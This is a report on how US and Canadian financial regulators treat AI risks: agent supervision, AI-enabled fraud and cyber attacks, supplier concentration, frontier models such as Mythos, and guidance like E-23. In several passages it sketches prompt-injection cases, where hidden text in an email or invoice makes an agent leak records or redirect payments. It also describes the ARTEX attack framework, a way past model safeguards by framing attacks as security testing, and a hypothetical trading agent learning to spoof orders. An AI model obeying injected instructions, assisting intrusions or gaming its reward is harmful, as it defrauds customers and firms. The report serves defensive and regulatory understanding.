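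FINRA also suggests monitoring which systems and data an agent can reach, deciding where a person must be involved, and limiting what the agent can do. In the example, the firm could prevent the agent from sending email, so that the broker must approve the draft before it is sent. This would prevent the first failure, but it would stop the others only if the broker noticed them. A broker can check an invented return against the fund's documents in a minute, but a preference for expensive funds is much harder to spot because each recommendation may look sensible and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

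### AI in the hands of criminals

Much of what FINRA says about AI and crime concerns stolen identities. It reports that fraudsters increasingly use generative AI to open accounts in other people's names and take over existing ones. They can use it to write a convincing phishing email based on a victim's social media posts, or to forge a driving licence or bank statement. Some firms ask new customers for a selfie to prove their identity, and a fraudster can pass this check with a fake made from the victim's photographs.

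Most of the suggested defences are ordinary. A firm can ask for further proof when a login looks unusual, or hold back a withdrawal if someone has just changed the password. If it catches one fraudulent application, it can look for similar accounts opened around the same time.

FINRA's claims about AI-assisted hacking are more cautious. It says it has "observed" ransomware, data breaches and account takeovers at member firms, but it lists AI-enabled cybercrime among emerging threats it knows about through its partnerships. One such threat is the use of generative AI to build malicious tools, which lets people without technical ability carry out sophisticated crimes. Bailey made a similar argument to the G20 eight months later, warning that frontier AI could change the economics of cyber attacks.

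FINRA also publishes a series of threat assessments on criminals' use of generative AI, *The Adversarial Use of Generative AI (GenAI) Threat Intelligence Product (TIP) Series*. In it, FINRA says it is concerned about harm to investors, broker-dealers and the securities market.

### Shared suppliers and the CORE programme

FINRA saw a rise in reports of cyberattacks and outages at its members' technology suppliers. It advises firms to find out whether the suppliers of their most important systems use generative AI in their products. It also suggests contract terms that prohibit a supplier from entering sensitive customer information into an open-source AI tool. Finally, it advises firms to look at the suppliers their own suppliers depend on.

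An individual brokerage cannot see how many of its competitors use the same supplier, but FINRA can. In January 2025 it asked member firms to update their information on the suppliers they use, particularly for critical systems. Later that year it launched a programme called Cyber & Operational Resilience (CORE) to use this kind of information.

Through CORE, FINRA's staff search internet traffic, security research, and reports from law enforcement and other regulators for signs of weaknesses at the listed suppliers. When they find one, they notify the firms that use the supplier and advise them on how to limit the damage. By the end of September 2025, FINRA had sent more than 6,000 notifications. This figure measures activity more than danger, because one flaw at a popular supplier can produce hundreds of notifications.

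A 2025 breach shows why such a map is useful. Attackers stole data from Salesloft Drift, a platform that connects an AI chat agent to widely used business software. The stolen data could help criminals attack brokerages and their suppliers, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity* page. FINRA learned that the breach had affected several of its members' suppliers, and notified the firms that used those suppliers or Salesloft. A brokerage could have been exposed through one of those suppliers without ever dealing with Salesloft.

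CORE gives firms earlier warning but does not make them less dependent on the same suppliers. A small brokerage may have no practical alternative to a product with a known flaw. CORE also covers technology suppliers in general. It would include an AI company that member firms relied on, but FINRA did not design it specifically to track AI models.

A second FINRA project, the Financial Intelligence Fusion Center, has a secure portal through which member firms, which often see an attack first, can share what they know with FINRA and receive intelligence back. FINRA had planned to launch the centre in early 2026, and by August it was describing the centre's early successes in a podcast.

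### How close FINRA comes to a warning about the whole market

FINRA comes closest to discussing a breakdown of the financial system in two passages of the oversight report. It says that AI agents could harm markets as well as investors and firms, and it says nearly the same about badly designed reward functions, the scoring rules that shape what an agent tries to achieve. It does not explain how the harm to markets would happen. One possibility is that a trading agent rewarded only for profit might learn to mislead other traders by placing orders it intends to cancel. That would harm the market, but it would be far less serious than a breakdown of the financial system.

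The other passage does explain how trouble could spread, through an outage at a supplier that many firms share. On its page about CORE, FINRA goes slightly further, saying that a single vulnerability at a widely used supplier "could have an outsized impact on the markets". This concern about concentration resembles one of Bailey's, but FINRA means technology suppliers of every kind, and the danger would exist without AI.

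FINRA does not predict in either passage that AI will destabilise the financial system. It does not estimate how many brokerages use the same AI model, or consider what would happen if their AI agents all sold at once.

### The January post on agents

On 27 January 2026, FINRA official Greg Ruppert published a post about member firms' use of AI agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) presented the post as FINRA sharpening its focus. FINRA staff had spoken to numerous firms and saw them moving from discussing agents to early practical use.

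Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes six types of agent:

- Conversational agents answer questions and carry out tasks by drawing on several systems.
- Software development agents write, test and repair code.
- Fraud detection agents run routine checks and pass on suspicious cases faster.
- Surveillance agents look for market manipulation, insider trading and money laundering.
- Process automation agents run and adjust business workflows.
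- Trade execution agents analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades.

The last type is most directly connected to market stability, but Ruppert gives no figures for how many firms use it or how much they trade with it. He says the agents work with "varying levels of human oversight", which could mean anything from a person approving every order to one reading a report at the end of the day.

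Ruppert repeated the seven risks from the oversight report and explained why agents are hard to supervise. They lack the unwritten knowledge that employees pick up on the job, and they may be less transparent and predictable than existing supervisory practices are designed for. A new employee given an odd instruction to move a customer's savings will probably ask a colleague, while an agent may just carry it out. Ruppert invited firms to tell FINRA about their plans and said the discussions would inform future guidance.

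### The March explainer on prompt injection

In March, FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* described prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. FINRA said the system cannot reliably tell these instructions from legitimate ones. This weakness becomes more serious once a firm gives the system access to its records.

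If the brokerage in the earlier example lets its agent read incoming mail, a criminal could steal customer records without breaking into anything. The criminal would send a message with instructions in invisible text to forward the records to an outside address. The agent already has permission to open the records and send email, so a security system that looks only for intruders might not detect the theft.

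FINRA says the threat is serious for firms of every size, but for different reasons. Small firms usually buy AI tools and depend on the supplier's security. Large firms may connect AI to customer databases and trading systems, which lets a successful attacker reach much more.

### The August cybersecurity practices

FINRA published *Cybersecurity Effective Practices* (2026) three weeks before Bailey's letter became public, but the document does not mention AI. It is dated 10 August and sets out 12 principles on subjects such as passwords, suppliers, staff training and recovery after an attack.

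Much of FINRA's advice would still help against attackers who use AI. It notes that criminals often exploit software flaws within hours of their disclosure, and recommends that firms install the most urgent updates first. It suggests keeping some backups physically isolated from any network, which Bailey also urged. It also advises firms to practise working offline, with manual procedures, printed instructions and other ways to reach key staff.

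The practices are meant for individual firms. FINRA suggests that firms include important suppliers in recovery exercises, but, unlike Bailey, it does not ask them to plan for a day when many of their competitors also cannot operate.

### No separate guidance on frontier models

FINRA had issued no separate guidance on frontier models by 26 November 2026, judging by the titles and summaries on its *Guidance* page. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), FINRA's counterpart overseeing investment dealers in Canada, had done so. CIRO's *Cybersecurity Alert* warned its members that advances in frontier models could make it faster both to discover software flaws and to exploit them. The alert also says that firms can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

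The closest FINRA came to addressing AI risk was an alert on 23 November about criminals using an open-source AI framework to attack financial and technology companies on a large scale. FINRA recommended that all member firms take immediate steps to protect themselves and pass the alert on to their suppliers. FINRA's summary does not name the framework. Ten days earlier, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) had described a tool that fits FINRA's description.

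ARTEX uses AI agents to carry out many steps of a break-in. A user describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into commands. In some attacks, they took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, which gives an intruder broad control of a system. The FBI links the tool to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another attack, a breach involving users of one cloud backup service gave the criminals access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts.

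ARTEX can run on frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. The attacks therefore did not depend on the most capable AI, and controls on the release of new frontier models, which Bailey asked governments to adopt, would not remove models that are already available. The speed of the attacks is also a problem for FINRA's August advice, because a three-hour attack could be over before a firm installs an urgent update, even if it does so the same evening.

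### Does the guidance create new duties?

FINRA says it does not, and repeated that disclaimer in the January post and the August practices.

Lawyers who advise brokerages expect the report to matter anyway. Goodwin (2026) calls it a key signal of where FINRA will direct its resources in the next round of examinations. According to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025), FINRA expects firms to be increasingly vigilant and to change their written supervisory procedures where necessary. Baker Donelson, another law firm, writes of "heightened expectations" and argues that generative AI needs closer scrutiny when firms rely on it for regulated work. Their reading is plausible, though law firms have a commercial reason to stress such risks.

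Rule 3110 requires a firm's supervisory system to be "reasonably" designed but does not list the checks the firm must carry out on a chatbot, so an examiner has to judge whether the system was reasonable. FINRA's published practices are an obvious place for the examiner to start. A firm can lawfully ignore all of them, but it should then be ready to explain what it did instead. InvestmentNews reported that strong supervision, clear limits on AI agents and good logs were already becoming baseline expectations by January, although FINRA had not changed its rules.

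FINRA repeatedly writes that firms "may want to consider" a step, without saying when a reasonable firm would have to take it. For example, it suggests storing prompts and outputs but does not say how long to keep them. A large broker can settle such questions with its own lawyers and engineers, but a ten-person firm using a supplier's chatbot may struggle even to find out which version of the model it is using.

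More precise rules would have drawbacks too. InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* quotes a commentator who preferred FINRA's approach to a prescriptive one because firms are still working out the uses and risks of generative AI. A detailed rule on chatbots written in 2024 might have barely covered agents that send emails and place trades. FINRA's flexible wording avoids that problem, but firms may learn what it means in practice only when an examiner criticises them.

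### The 2027 oversight report

FINRA's next annual oversight report could answer some of these questions, but it had not appeared on FINRA's guidance list by 26 November 2026, so any changes to the AI section were still unknown. The report was not yet late, since FINRA released the 2026 edition on 9 December 2025 and the previous two in January.

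## What did the Canadian report on AI in banks and insurers find?

About half of Canada's federally regulated financial institutions used AI in 2023, up from about 30% in 2019, according to a joint report that OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) published in September 2024. Seventy percent expected to use it by 2026. The agencies concluded that AI would affect the whole financial system, including institutions that chose not to adopt it.

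The report is now dated, because it describes a time when the industry was mostly experimenting with generative AI and had barely begun to think about agents. OSFI has since addressed AI again in an industry forum and in guideline E-23.

### Who answered, and what they said about adoption

The figures come from the voluntary December 2023 questionnaire on AI and quantum computing. OSFI and FCAC did not publish the number of institutions that replied, so it is hard to know how well the answers represent the more than 400 that OSFI supervises. Institutions with AI projects to describe may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the percentages.

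The agencies also defined AI broadly enough to include many kinds of machine learning. An insurer with one old statistical model for spotting false claims could therefore count as an AI user, just like a bank with chatbots in every department.

The 70% figure adds up respondents' own plans and is not a forecast by OSFI. Over the same three years, 75% planned to invest in AI. About a quarter of insurers named underwriting or claims management among their main uses of AI. Banks and other deposit-takers were extending AI to trading, credit risk and the management of their cash. Generative AI was less advanced, with most institutions, especially small ones, still building prototypes.

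OSFI does not appear to have repeated the questionnaire, so nobody can check the projection directly. The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey Highlights 2026* (2026), which surveyed 54 senior risk specialists in February and March 2026, is the nearest test. Nearly all said their organisations used AI, though most described this use as limited or moderate. The organisations mainly used it to gather information and support internal work, and did not let it replace human judgement.

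This suggests that 70% was, if anything, too low. But the central bank surveyed a different group, which included pension funds, investment managers and credit unions, and 54 replies are weak evidence about the many small insurers and trust companies that OSFI supervises. Counting users has also become less informative now that nearly every institution uses AI. It would be more useful to know how many institutions let AI approve loans or place trades without a person checking.

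### Risks from an institution's own AI

The agencies separated the risks an institution takes on by using AI from those that reach it through other people's use.

Respondents' top concern among internal risks was data, including its privacy and quality. The agencies also stressed that AI models are hard to explain. A traditional credit model might use a dozen factors that an analyst can list. An AI model learns far more parameters from data, so a bank that uses one may be unable to tell a customer why it refused a mortgage.

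A model can be biased against customers of a particular religion even if it isn't given their religion, because it can infer it from a name or postal code. To test for this accurately, a bank would need to collect its customers' religions, which creates a new privacy risk. The agencies pointed out that the European Union's AI Act makes an exception to privacy law for this purpose, but they did not propose one for Canada.

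Most institutions bought at least some of their AI from suppliers, who are often reluctant to reveal how their products work. The institutions are still responsible for the results.

### Risks from other people's AI

OSFI and FCAC thought, as Bailey did two years later, that AI could change the economics of cyber attacks. Criminals had mostly preferred large institutions, but the two agencies warned that small ones could become more attractive targets.

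AI could also hurt an institution through its borrowers. People who lose their jobs to automation may stop repaying their loans, and so may companies whose business AI makes obsolete.

The agencies' most original point was that banks might no longer be able to count on deposits staying put if AI agents moved customers' money between banks to earn the most interest. Apps already do this in some countries. Banks make loans that last years using money that depositors can withdraw at any time, which works because most people leave their savings where they are.

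### Eight pitfalls

The agencies thought that AI's greatest effect was arguably on risk management itself, and described eight ways it can go wrong:

- The institution adopts AI faster than it learns to manage the risks.
- Separate teams handle model risk, cyber risk and so on, and nobody oversees AI as a whole.
- Staff assess a model once, for one kind of risk, and do not return to it.
- There is no fallback, such as a backup system or a human check, if a model misbehaves.
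- Controls do not cover generative AI, so employees may paste confidential data into a public chatbot.
- Employees and senior managers receive too little training.
- The institution adopts or avoids AI without a strategy.
- Managers assume that an institution that does not use AI faces no AI risks.

A bank can easily fall into the second pitfall even when every team does its job well. Suppose it buys a customer chatbot. The model team tests the chatbot's answers and the security team tests its defences, but neither asks what happens to customers if the supplier withdraws the product.

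### Where the borrowed figures came from

Several of the report's most quotable numbers did not come from the questionnaire. InvestmentNews repeated some of them in August 2026, including the finding that 91% of financial institutions worldwide were rethinking voice verification, which identifies callers by their voices.

That number appears to come from BioCatch's *2024 AI, Fraud, and Financial Crime Survey* (2024). BioCatch commissioned the online survey, which ran in January and February 2024 and covered 600 managers who worked on fraud, money laundering, risk or compliance in 11 countries, including Canada. In its press release, BioCatch (2024) reported that 91% of respondents said their organisation was rethinking voice verification "for big customers". OSFI and FCAC left out those three words. Like BioCatch's survey report, they also described the figure as a share of institutions,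 but it is a share of the managers who responded.

BioCatch also stood to gain from the result, because it sells software that identifies customers by how they type, swipe and use an app, an alternative to checking their voices. Voice cloning is a real problem, but the survey is weak evidence of how many banks were about to change their systems. "Rethinking" could mean anything from discussing voice verification at one meeting to planning to switch it off.

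The $5.4 billion loss from the July 2024 IT outage covers less than the joint report suggests. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the final report of a later industry forum, specifies that the estimate is for the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It is therefore neither a worldwide total nor a figure for the financial sector.

OSFI and FCAC cited the International Monetary Fund for the estimate that AI automation will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Affected jobs will not necessarily be lost, and the agencies treated widespread job losses only as a possibility.

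### The second industry forum and AGILE

OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, held the first Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence in 2022. It produced four principles known as EDGE, for explainability, data, governance and ethics. In the joint report, OSFI and FCAC acknowledged that the principles may not have dealt well enough with difficult practical trade-offs, and said a second forum would look for more specific practices.

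The second forum, FIFAI II, brought together more than 170 people from banks, insurers, universities, government and consumer groups. Fifty-six experts attended the first workshop, on security and cybersecurity, on 28 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *Balancing innovation and risk*. Workshops on financial crime and financial stability followed in October, and one on consumer protection in November. FCAC's *Final report from the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the result on 25 March 2026, two days after OSFI published its *FIFAI II* (2026) page.

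The final report introduced a framework called AGILE:

- **Awareness:** boards should follow new AI risks and include them in stress tests.
- **Guardrails:** institutions should keep people involved in high-impact decisions and check their suppliers more thoroughly.
- **Innovation:** institutions should invest boldly in AI, including for their own defence.
- **Learning:** employees and consumers both need to understand AI better.
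- **Ecosystem resiliency:** companies and authorities should share information about threats and plan together for failures.

AGILE is broad enough that few people in finance would object to any of it. The more specific material is in the workshop reports.

### What the stability workshop said

The workshop on 29 October 2025 came closest to the FSB's subject. More than 50 experts discussed how AI could cause problems at one institution to spread through the financial system. Most agreed that AI could increase the risks to financial stability unless someone acted to prevent this.

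In OSFI's *FIFAI II* report on the workshop, participants also warned that AI agents managing a company's cash could react faster than people to news, social media rumours or a change in interest rates. The final report added that in a crisis this could speed up deposit withdrawals and destabilise banks.

If a false rumour about a bank spread one morning, a human treasurer with $20 million there might telephone the bank, ask colleagues and decide that afternoon. An agent could move the money within a minute. If thousands of companies used similar agents that read the same news, the bank could lose a large share of its funding before its managers issued a denial. The final report separately warns that criminals could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread false claims about a bank's solvency. The two dangers are worse together, because the false claims would need to fool only the agents.

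This scenario is still hypothetical, and neither report includes an example of an AI agent causing a run or an estimate of how much corporate cash such agents control.

The workshop's other main concern was correlated behaviour, in which firms using AI all buy or sell at the same time. The 2024 report had already raised this danger. Participants thought this could happen if trading models learned from similar data, and that shares and exchange-traded derivatives were most exposed. They also worried about unregulated firms, which might adopt complex AI tools sooner and with weaker controls, and about small investors whose trading agents respond to the same signals.

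Some participants disagreed, arguing that existing controls already make herding less likely and that price swings are a normal part of their business. Canadian institutions have also built their own trading models, which should make them less likely to act alike. This argument has some merit, but two banks can build their models separately and still train them on the same price history. Separate models reduce herding only if they make different decisions under stress, and the participants offered no test of whether they do.

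The organisers also asked participants to pick up to two effects of AI that contributed most to systemic risk. Autonomous AI that influences markets was chosen by 44%, ahead of dependence on a few suppliers (32%) and feedback loops between AI systems (30%). In a group this size, 44% is about two dozen people, so the ranking shows little beyond what worried the participants. On a separate question about suppliers, 52% supported new legislation to regulate companies that provide AI services, and only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting.

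Participants compared an AI agent to a rogue trader, an employee who makes large unauthorised bets, and thought it needed similar controls. They suggested that when one agent supervises another, the two should run on different models. Otherwise the supervisor may have the same flaw that caused the error. They also suggested early warning systems and clear thresholds for circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

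### Are these OSFI's views?

The forum's conclusions are those of its participants. According to a notice at its start, the final report is not guidance and does not necessarily reflect the views of OSFI or the other sponsors. The March 2026 prediction of AI-driven bank runs is therefore the participants', not OSFI's. OSFI and FCAC did issue the 2024 report, including its milder warning about deposits, under their own names.

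Superintendent Peter Routledge gave his own view at the stability workshop, and sounded more worried about timidity than recklessness. He asked institutions whether they were "hiding behind incrementalism" while they waited for a regulator to act.

A year later, on 7 October 2026, he said OSFI had moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*). These might take the form of an AI "safety code", which would probably build on the forum's work. OSFI had no draft, but consultation could begin as early as spring. If OSFI goes ahead, some of the participants' ideas could become its own expectations.

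### How guideline E-23 came to cover AI

OSFI already has one detailed set of expectations for AI, in its guideline on model risk, the risk of losses from a flawed or misused model. The 2017 version applied only to banks and other deposit-takers. It also covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to DWW's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*. So it covered a model that estimated the chance of default, but probably not a chatbot that answered customers in words.

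In November 2023 OSFI proposed a new version of the guideline that named AI and machine learning in the definition of a model. The draft was due to take effect in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing financial risk management*. Institutions objected that a year was too short to prepare and asked for three. OSFI published the final text on 11 September 2025 and set the start date at 1 May 2027, giving institutions just under 20 months to prepare. It extended the guideline to insurers and all other federally regulated institutions, but dropped its proposal to include pension plans.

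OSFI's *Guideline E-23* now defines a model as something that applies assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, to turn input data into results. Institutions complained that the definition was too broad. OSFI replied that the breadth was deliberate and that the amount of work should depend on the risk.

Suppose a bank buys an AI model to decide on small-business loans. Under E-23, OSFI expects the bank to:

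1. record the model in a central inventory, with its owner, data sources, approved uses and known limits;
2. rate its risk, considering such things as the size of the loan portfolio, the effect on customers and how much the model decides by itself;
3. have someone independent of the developers review it before approval;
4. test it in the bank's live systems, then monitor it for errors and for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change;
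5. prepare a fallback in case it fails, and keep the old model for a time after retiring it.

If the bank also used a chatbot to summarise internal memos, it could rate that risk as negligible and skip most of these steps. Institutions had asked whether they could exclude such uses from the requirements for high-risk models, and OSFI left the decision to them.

OSFI was less flexible about outside suppliers. In its *Guideline E-23* letter to the industry, OSFI refused a general grace period in which institutions could use a supplier's updated model before checking it, although they may allow limited exceptions. It also made no allowance for suppliers who will not share documentation. A small insurer may struggle with this, because it has little power to make a large AI company explain its model. If the company refuses, the insurer can only restrict how it uses the product or do without it.

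E-23 does little about the correlated behaviour that worried participants at the stability workshop. OSFI expects more from institutions whose failure could harm others, but each institution still reviews only its own models and may not know that its competitors have bought the same ones. The institutions' inventories will record which models came from suppliers and what each model depends on. OSFI could compare these inventories to find shared weaknesses, but the guideline does not commit it to doing so.

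## What did OSFI say about frontier AI in 2026?

In April 2026, OSFI warned banks and insurers that frontier AI was giving them less time to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. In July it published advice on the generative AI and agents that institutions use themselves, and in October it made frontier AI the focus of its autumn risk update. OSFI had planned no short-term changes to its guidelines in April, but by October Superintendent Peter Routledge was considering minimum standards for AI.

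### The April meetings about Mythos

The first meeting was in Washington on 7 April, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of some of the largest US banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced.

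Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Trump administration at the time because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Some people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was systemic risk, not the dispute.

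Canada's meeting followed on Friday 10 April. The Bank of Canada leads the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a partnership of public bodies and companies whose members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and OSFI. A Bank spokesperson confirmed to Karadeglija (2026) that the group had discussed Mythos. A person quoted in *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, said the executives met to share information and were not dealing with an active or imminent attack.

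OSFI told Bloomberg that it was talking to institutions about how such models could affect the resilience of the financial system. It said that it and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the government's cybersecurity agency, would pass on information about threats, but that it did not plan "short-term changes to its existing guidelines".

### Where AI ranked in the April outlook

OSFI published its Annual Risk Outlook for 2026–27 on 14 April, four days after the Canadian meeting. OSFI lists the risks in order of importance:

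1. mortgages and other loans secured by homes;
2. non-bank financial institutions, such as hedge funds and private lenders;
3. funding and liquidity, meaning an institution's ability to raise cash when it needs it;
4. "other risks", a group that includes AI, cyber attacks, outside suppliers, business lending and money laundering.

AI was not one of the three risks OSFI named in its news release about the outlook. The mortgage problem was more immediate and easier to measure. As of January 2026, 3.1 million mortgages, just over half of the total, were due for renewal by the end of 2027. About 1.3 million of them dated from 2021 and 2022, when rates were low, and would be renewing for the first time. OSFI expected those borrowers' monthly payments to rise materially.

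The outlook covers AI only briefly. OSFI wrote that AI can make institutions more efficient and competitive, but that adopting it creates more points of vulnerability and amplifies their existing risks. In a separate passage on cyber attacks, it noted that criminals' AI tools were increasing the speed and scale of the threat. The main text does not mention Mythos or frontier AI. OSFI had probably written most of the outlook before the meetings, since such a document takes more than a week to prepare.

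The low ranking doesn't necessarily mean that OSFI was indifferent. OSFI expected flaws in widely used software to remain the most persistent and damaging technology risk, and a model like Mythos can help attackers find those flaws. It also planned cyber tests based on threat intelligence, reviews of selected institutions and a fourth round of data collection on their suppliers.

The outlook contains one remark close to Bailey's concern about AI valuations. In the section on funding, OSFI wrote that doubts about the feasibility of "debt-funded AI investments by large tech firms" had contributed to episodes of market volatility. OSFI was explaining recent market conditions, and added that Canadian institutions had continued to raise money effectively. It did not say that AI shares were too expensive or warn that their price might fall.

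### The email of 29 April

Two weeks after the outlook, OSFI emailed the institutions' chief technology, information security and risk officers to warn that Mythos and other advanced models left institutions much less time to deal with risks. Reuters later obtained the email through an access-to-information request, and GDN Online carried the Reuters report.

Officials had redacted much of the rest before releasing it. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026) concluded in July that OSFI's recommendations were still partly hidden.

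The hidden part of OSFI's email is probably public now. In the visible part, OSFI refers to "this bulletin" and describes it as a set of sound practices grounded in existing guidance. That description fits OSFI's April 2026 bulletin on frontier AI, which begins with nearly the same sentence about Mythos and shrinking timeframes. OSFI almost certainly first distributed the bulletin in this email.

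### When the April bulletin became public

The bulletin carries a month but no day, and published accounts of it conflict.

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault seems to have credited OSFI with guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The firm writes that OSFI published guidance on frontier AI in May 2026, numbered ITSAP.10.050. OSFI's own bulletin lists ITSAP.10.050 among the links at the end, as an April publication of the cyber centre. The firm also quotes several phrases from the guidance that do not appear in OSFI's bulletin, including advice to "assign clear ownership of AI-related activities". The firm's May date is therefore not evidence of when OSFI published the bulletin.

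OSFI does not appear to have released the bulletin publicly in April either. BLG's *Federal Financial Institutions Legislative and Regulatory Reporter* (2026) lists three OSFI publications for that month, on risk, accounting and the licensing of new banks, but not the bulletin. A law firm's monthly summary may be incomplete, however.

Coverage in mid-July suggests the April bulletin was still hard to find. Reuters reported the email as a disclosure and did not mention a public version of the advice. In its July bulletin, OSFI said it had "raised awareness" of frontier AI earlier in the year, but the list of related links leaves out the April bulletin, the most obvious one to include.

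The bulletin was public by the week of 31 August, when Wealth Professional cited it in an article about Bailey's letter. OSFI had sent it privately on 29 April, so it made the bulletin public within the next four months, most likely after mid-July. OSFI may have posted it on its website earlier without an announcement, and reporters may have missed it.

Technology and risk chiefs at the large institutions had the warning four months before Bailey's letter appeared, but depositors, investors and smaller suppliers may not have seen it until the summer.

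### Why OSFI thought patching was too slow

Institutions have traditionally assumed that some time passes between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, because working out how to exploit a flaw takes skill. Many therefore scan their systems periodically and install updates on a fixed schedule.

OSFI argued in April that frontier AI removes much of that time, because a model such as Mythos works "at machine speed". Such a model can also chain flaws, using several in sequence. For example, one flaw might let an intruder read a file of passwords, and another might let him use a stolen password to take control of a server. Neither flaw would be a disaster alone, so a bank that ranks flaws one at a time may put off fixing both.

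OSFI's bulletin warned of "near-simultaneous exploitation" of institutions that rely on periodic scans and fixed patch cycles. Suppose a flaw in software that 40 institutions use becomes known on the first of the month, and all of them install updates on the 20th. An attacker who needs six weeks to write a working exploit will be too late, but one who uses a model to write it overnight can run the same program against all 40 for almost three weeks. This warning is the closest the bulletin comes to discussing systemic risk, and the closest it comes to Bailey's later warning about disruption at many firms at once.

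OSFI also mentioned zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about before the software's maker has produced a fix. Faster patching would not help against these, because banks would have no patch to install.

OSFI acknowledged, as Bailey later did, that frequent patching can cause outages. It added that technology suppliers might struggle to keep their services running while they fixed a constant stream of flaws. A bank could therefore lose a service because its supplier was rushing to patch it.

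OSFI described frontier AI as a lasting change in the threat and "not a discrete or time-limited event", so a single emergency round of repairs would not be enough.

### What OSFI recommended in April

OSFI tied its advice to its guidelines on technology (B-13), outside suppliers (B-10) and operational resilience, the ability to keep important services running through a disruption (E-21). Its resilience expectations did not take effect until 1 September 2026, so institutions were still preparing to meet them when the email arrived.

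The main suggestions were:

- **B-13, before an attack:** test and install updates faster, keep a current list of the technology behind critical services, and use login methods that a phishing email cannot defeat.
- **B-13, when no quick fix is possible:** divide the network into sections and restrict access, so that an intruder who enters one part cannot reach the rest.
- **B-13, during an attack:** use AI to spot unusual behaviour and sort alerts, after testing the defences against AI-enabled techniques.
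- **E-21:** simplify the process for approving changes to systems, and test backups and recovery plans under realistic conditions.
- **B-10:** check whether suppliers can keep operating while they install many urgent updates.

OSFI also suggested that institutions use cryptographic verification for internal messages. If a caller who sounds like the finance chief orders a transfer, the employee could then check for a digital signature, which an impostor cannot produce by cloning a voice.

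Most of this is standard security practice, and the difference is speed. OSFI does not set a deadline in days or hours for installing an urgent update, or explain how much testing an institution may skip to go faster. A large bank has engineers who can make these hard decisions, but a small trust company may have to wait for its software supplier.

OSFI warned that institutions that do not use AI in defence "could face a widening capability gap" as attackers adopt frontier models. In June, Royal Bank of Canada's head of AI, Bruce Ross, told Reuters that the industry was responding to Mythos by building its own AI defences.

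Canadian institutions may not have been able to use the strongest model, Mythos, at first, because Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The Canadian government said it had access, but in July it was still unclear whether any Canadian bank did. That month, according to McCarthy Tétrault, Anthropic made a version of Mythos generally available as Fable 5. This would have helped banks, but also attackers wherever its safeguards failed.

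### What the July bulletin added

OSFI's April bulletin is mostly about attackers, while its 13 July bulletin covers the generative AI and agents that institutions choose to use. The July bulletin again relies on B-13, E-21 and B-10, and refers readers to E-23 for the risks of the models themselves.

OSFI's main concern about generative AI was that institutions might trust wrong answers. An agent can also act on a wrong answer before anyone reads it. For example, an agent that can install the code it writes may bring down a payment service if that code is faulty. OSFI suggested treating AI output as one input to a decision, checking AI-written code before use and requiring approval for high-risk actions. It also suggested strict controls on changes, because a supplier's update can alter how an AI system behaves even when the bank has changed nothing.

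The most detailed new material covers what an agent can access. Suppose a bank uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices, compare each one with the contract and prepare the payment. To save time, the bank gives the agent an accounts manager's login, which also lets it change a supplier's bank details and release money.

A criminal then sends an invoice containing hidden instructions, which is the kind of prompt injection attack FINRA had described in March. The agent changes the supplier's account number and pays the criminal. The manager is allowed to take each of these steps, so they trigger no alert, and the bank's records show the manager's name.

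OSFI's suggestions under B-13 would each help in this case. If the agent had its own identity, the records would show that it had made the payment. If it had only the permissions it needed, it could not have changed the account number. Credentials that expire quickly would be of little use to a thief who copied them. The bank could also limit the agent to an approved list of tools and require a person to approve any payment to a new account.

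Human approval is the weakest of these protections if the person approving hundreds of payments a day stops reading them. Requiring approval also reduces the time the agent saves, which gives managers a reason to require it less often. OSFI left institutions to decide which actions have enough impact to need approval.

OSFI's wording was slightly softer in July than in April. In April, it wrote that it expected institutions to make sure their governance covered new threats, while in July it wrote that they "can assess" whether their governance did so. Both bulletins are based on the same guidelines, so the change probably makes little difference to what a supervisor can ask for.

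### Dependence on AI suppliers

In April, OSFI worried that suppliers would struggle to keep up with repairs. In July, it added that a failure in an AI system could disrupt several institutions at once because they may rely on the same outside models, data and connections.

A bank may not know that it has this problem. Three banks could buy fraud-detection software from three companies, all of which use the same developer's model. If the model fails, all three lose their fraud checks on the same day, although each thought it had chosen a different supplier. McCarthy Tétrault notes that a supplier that builds another company's model into its product may also pass on that company's separate terms, which can leave gaps in the bank's contractual protection.

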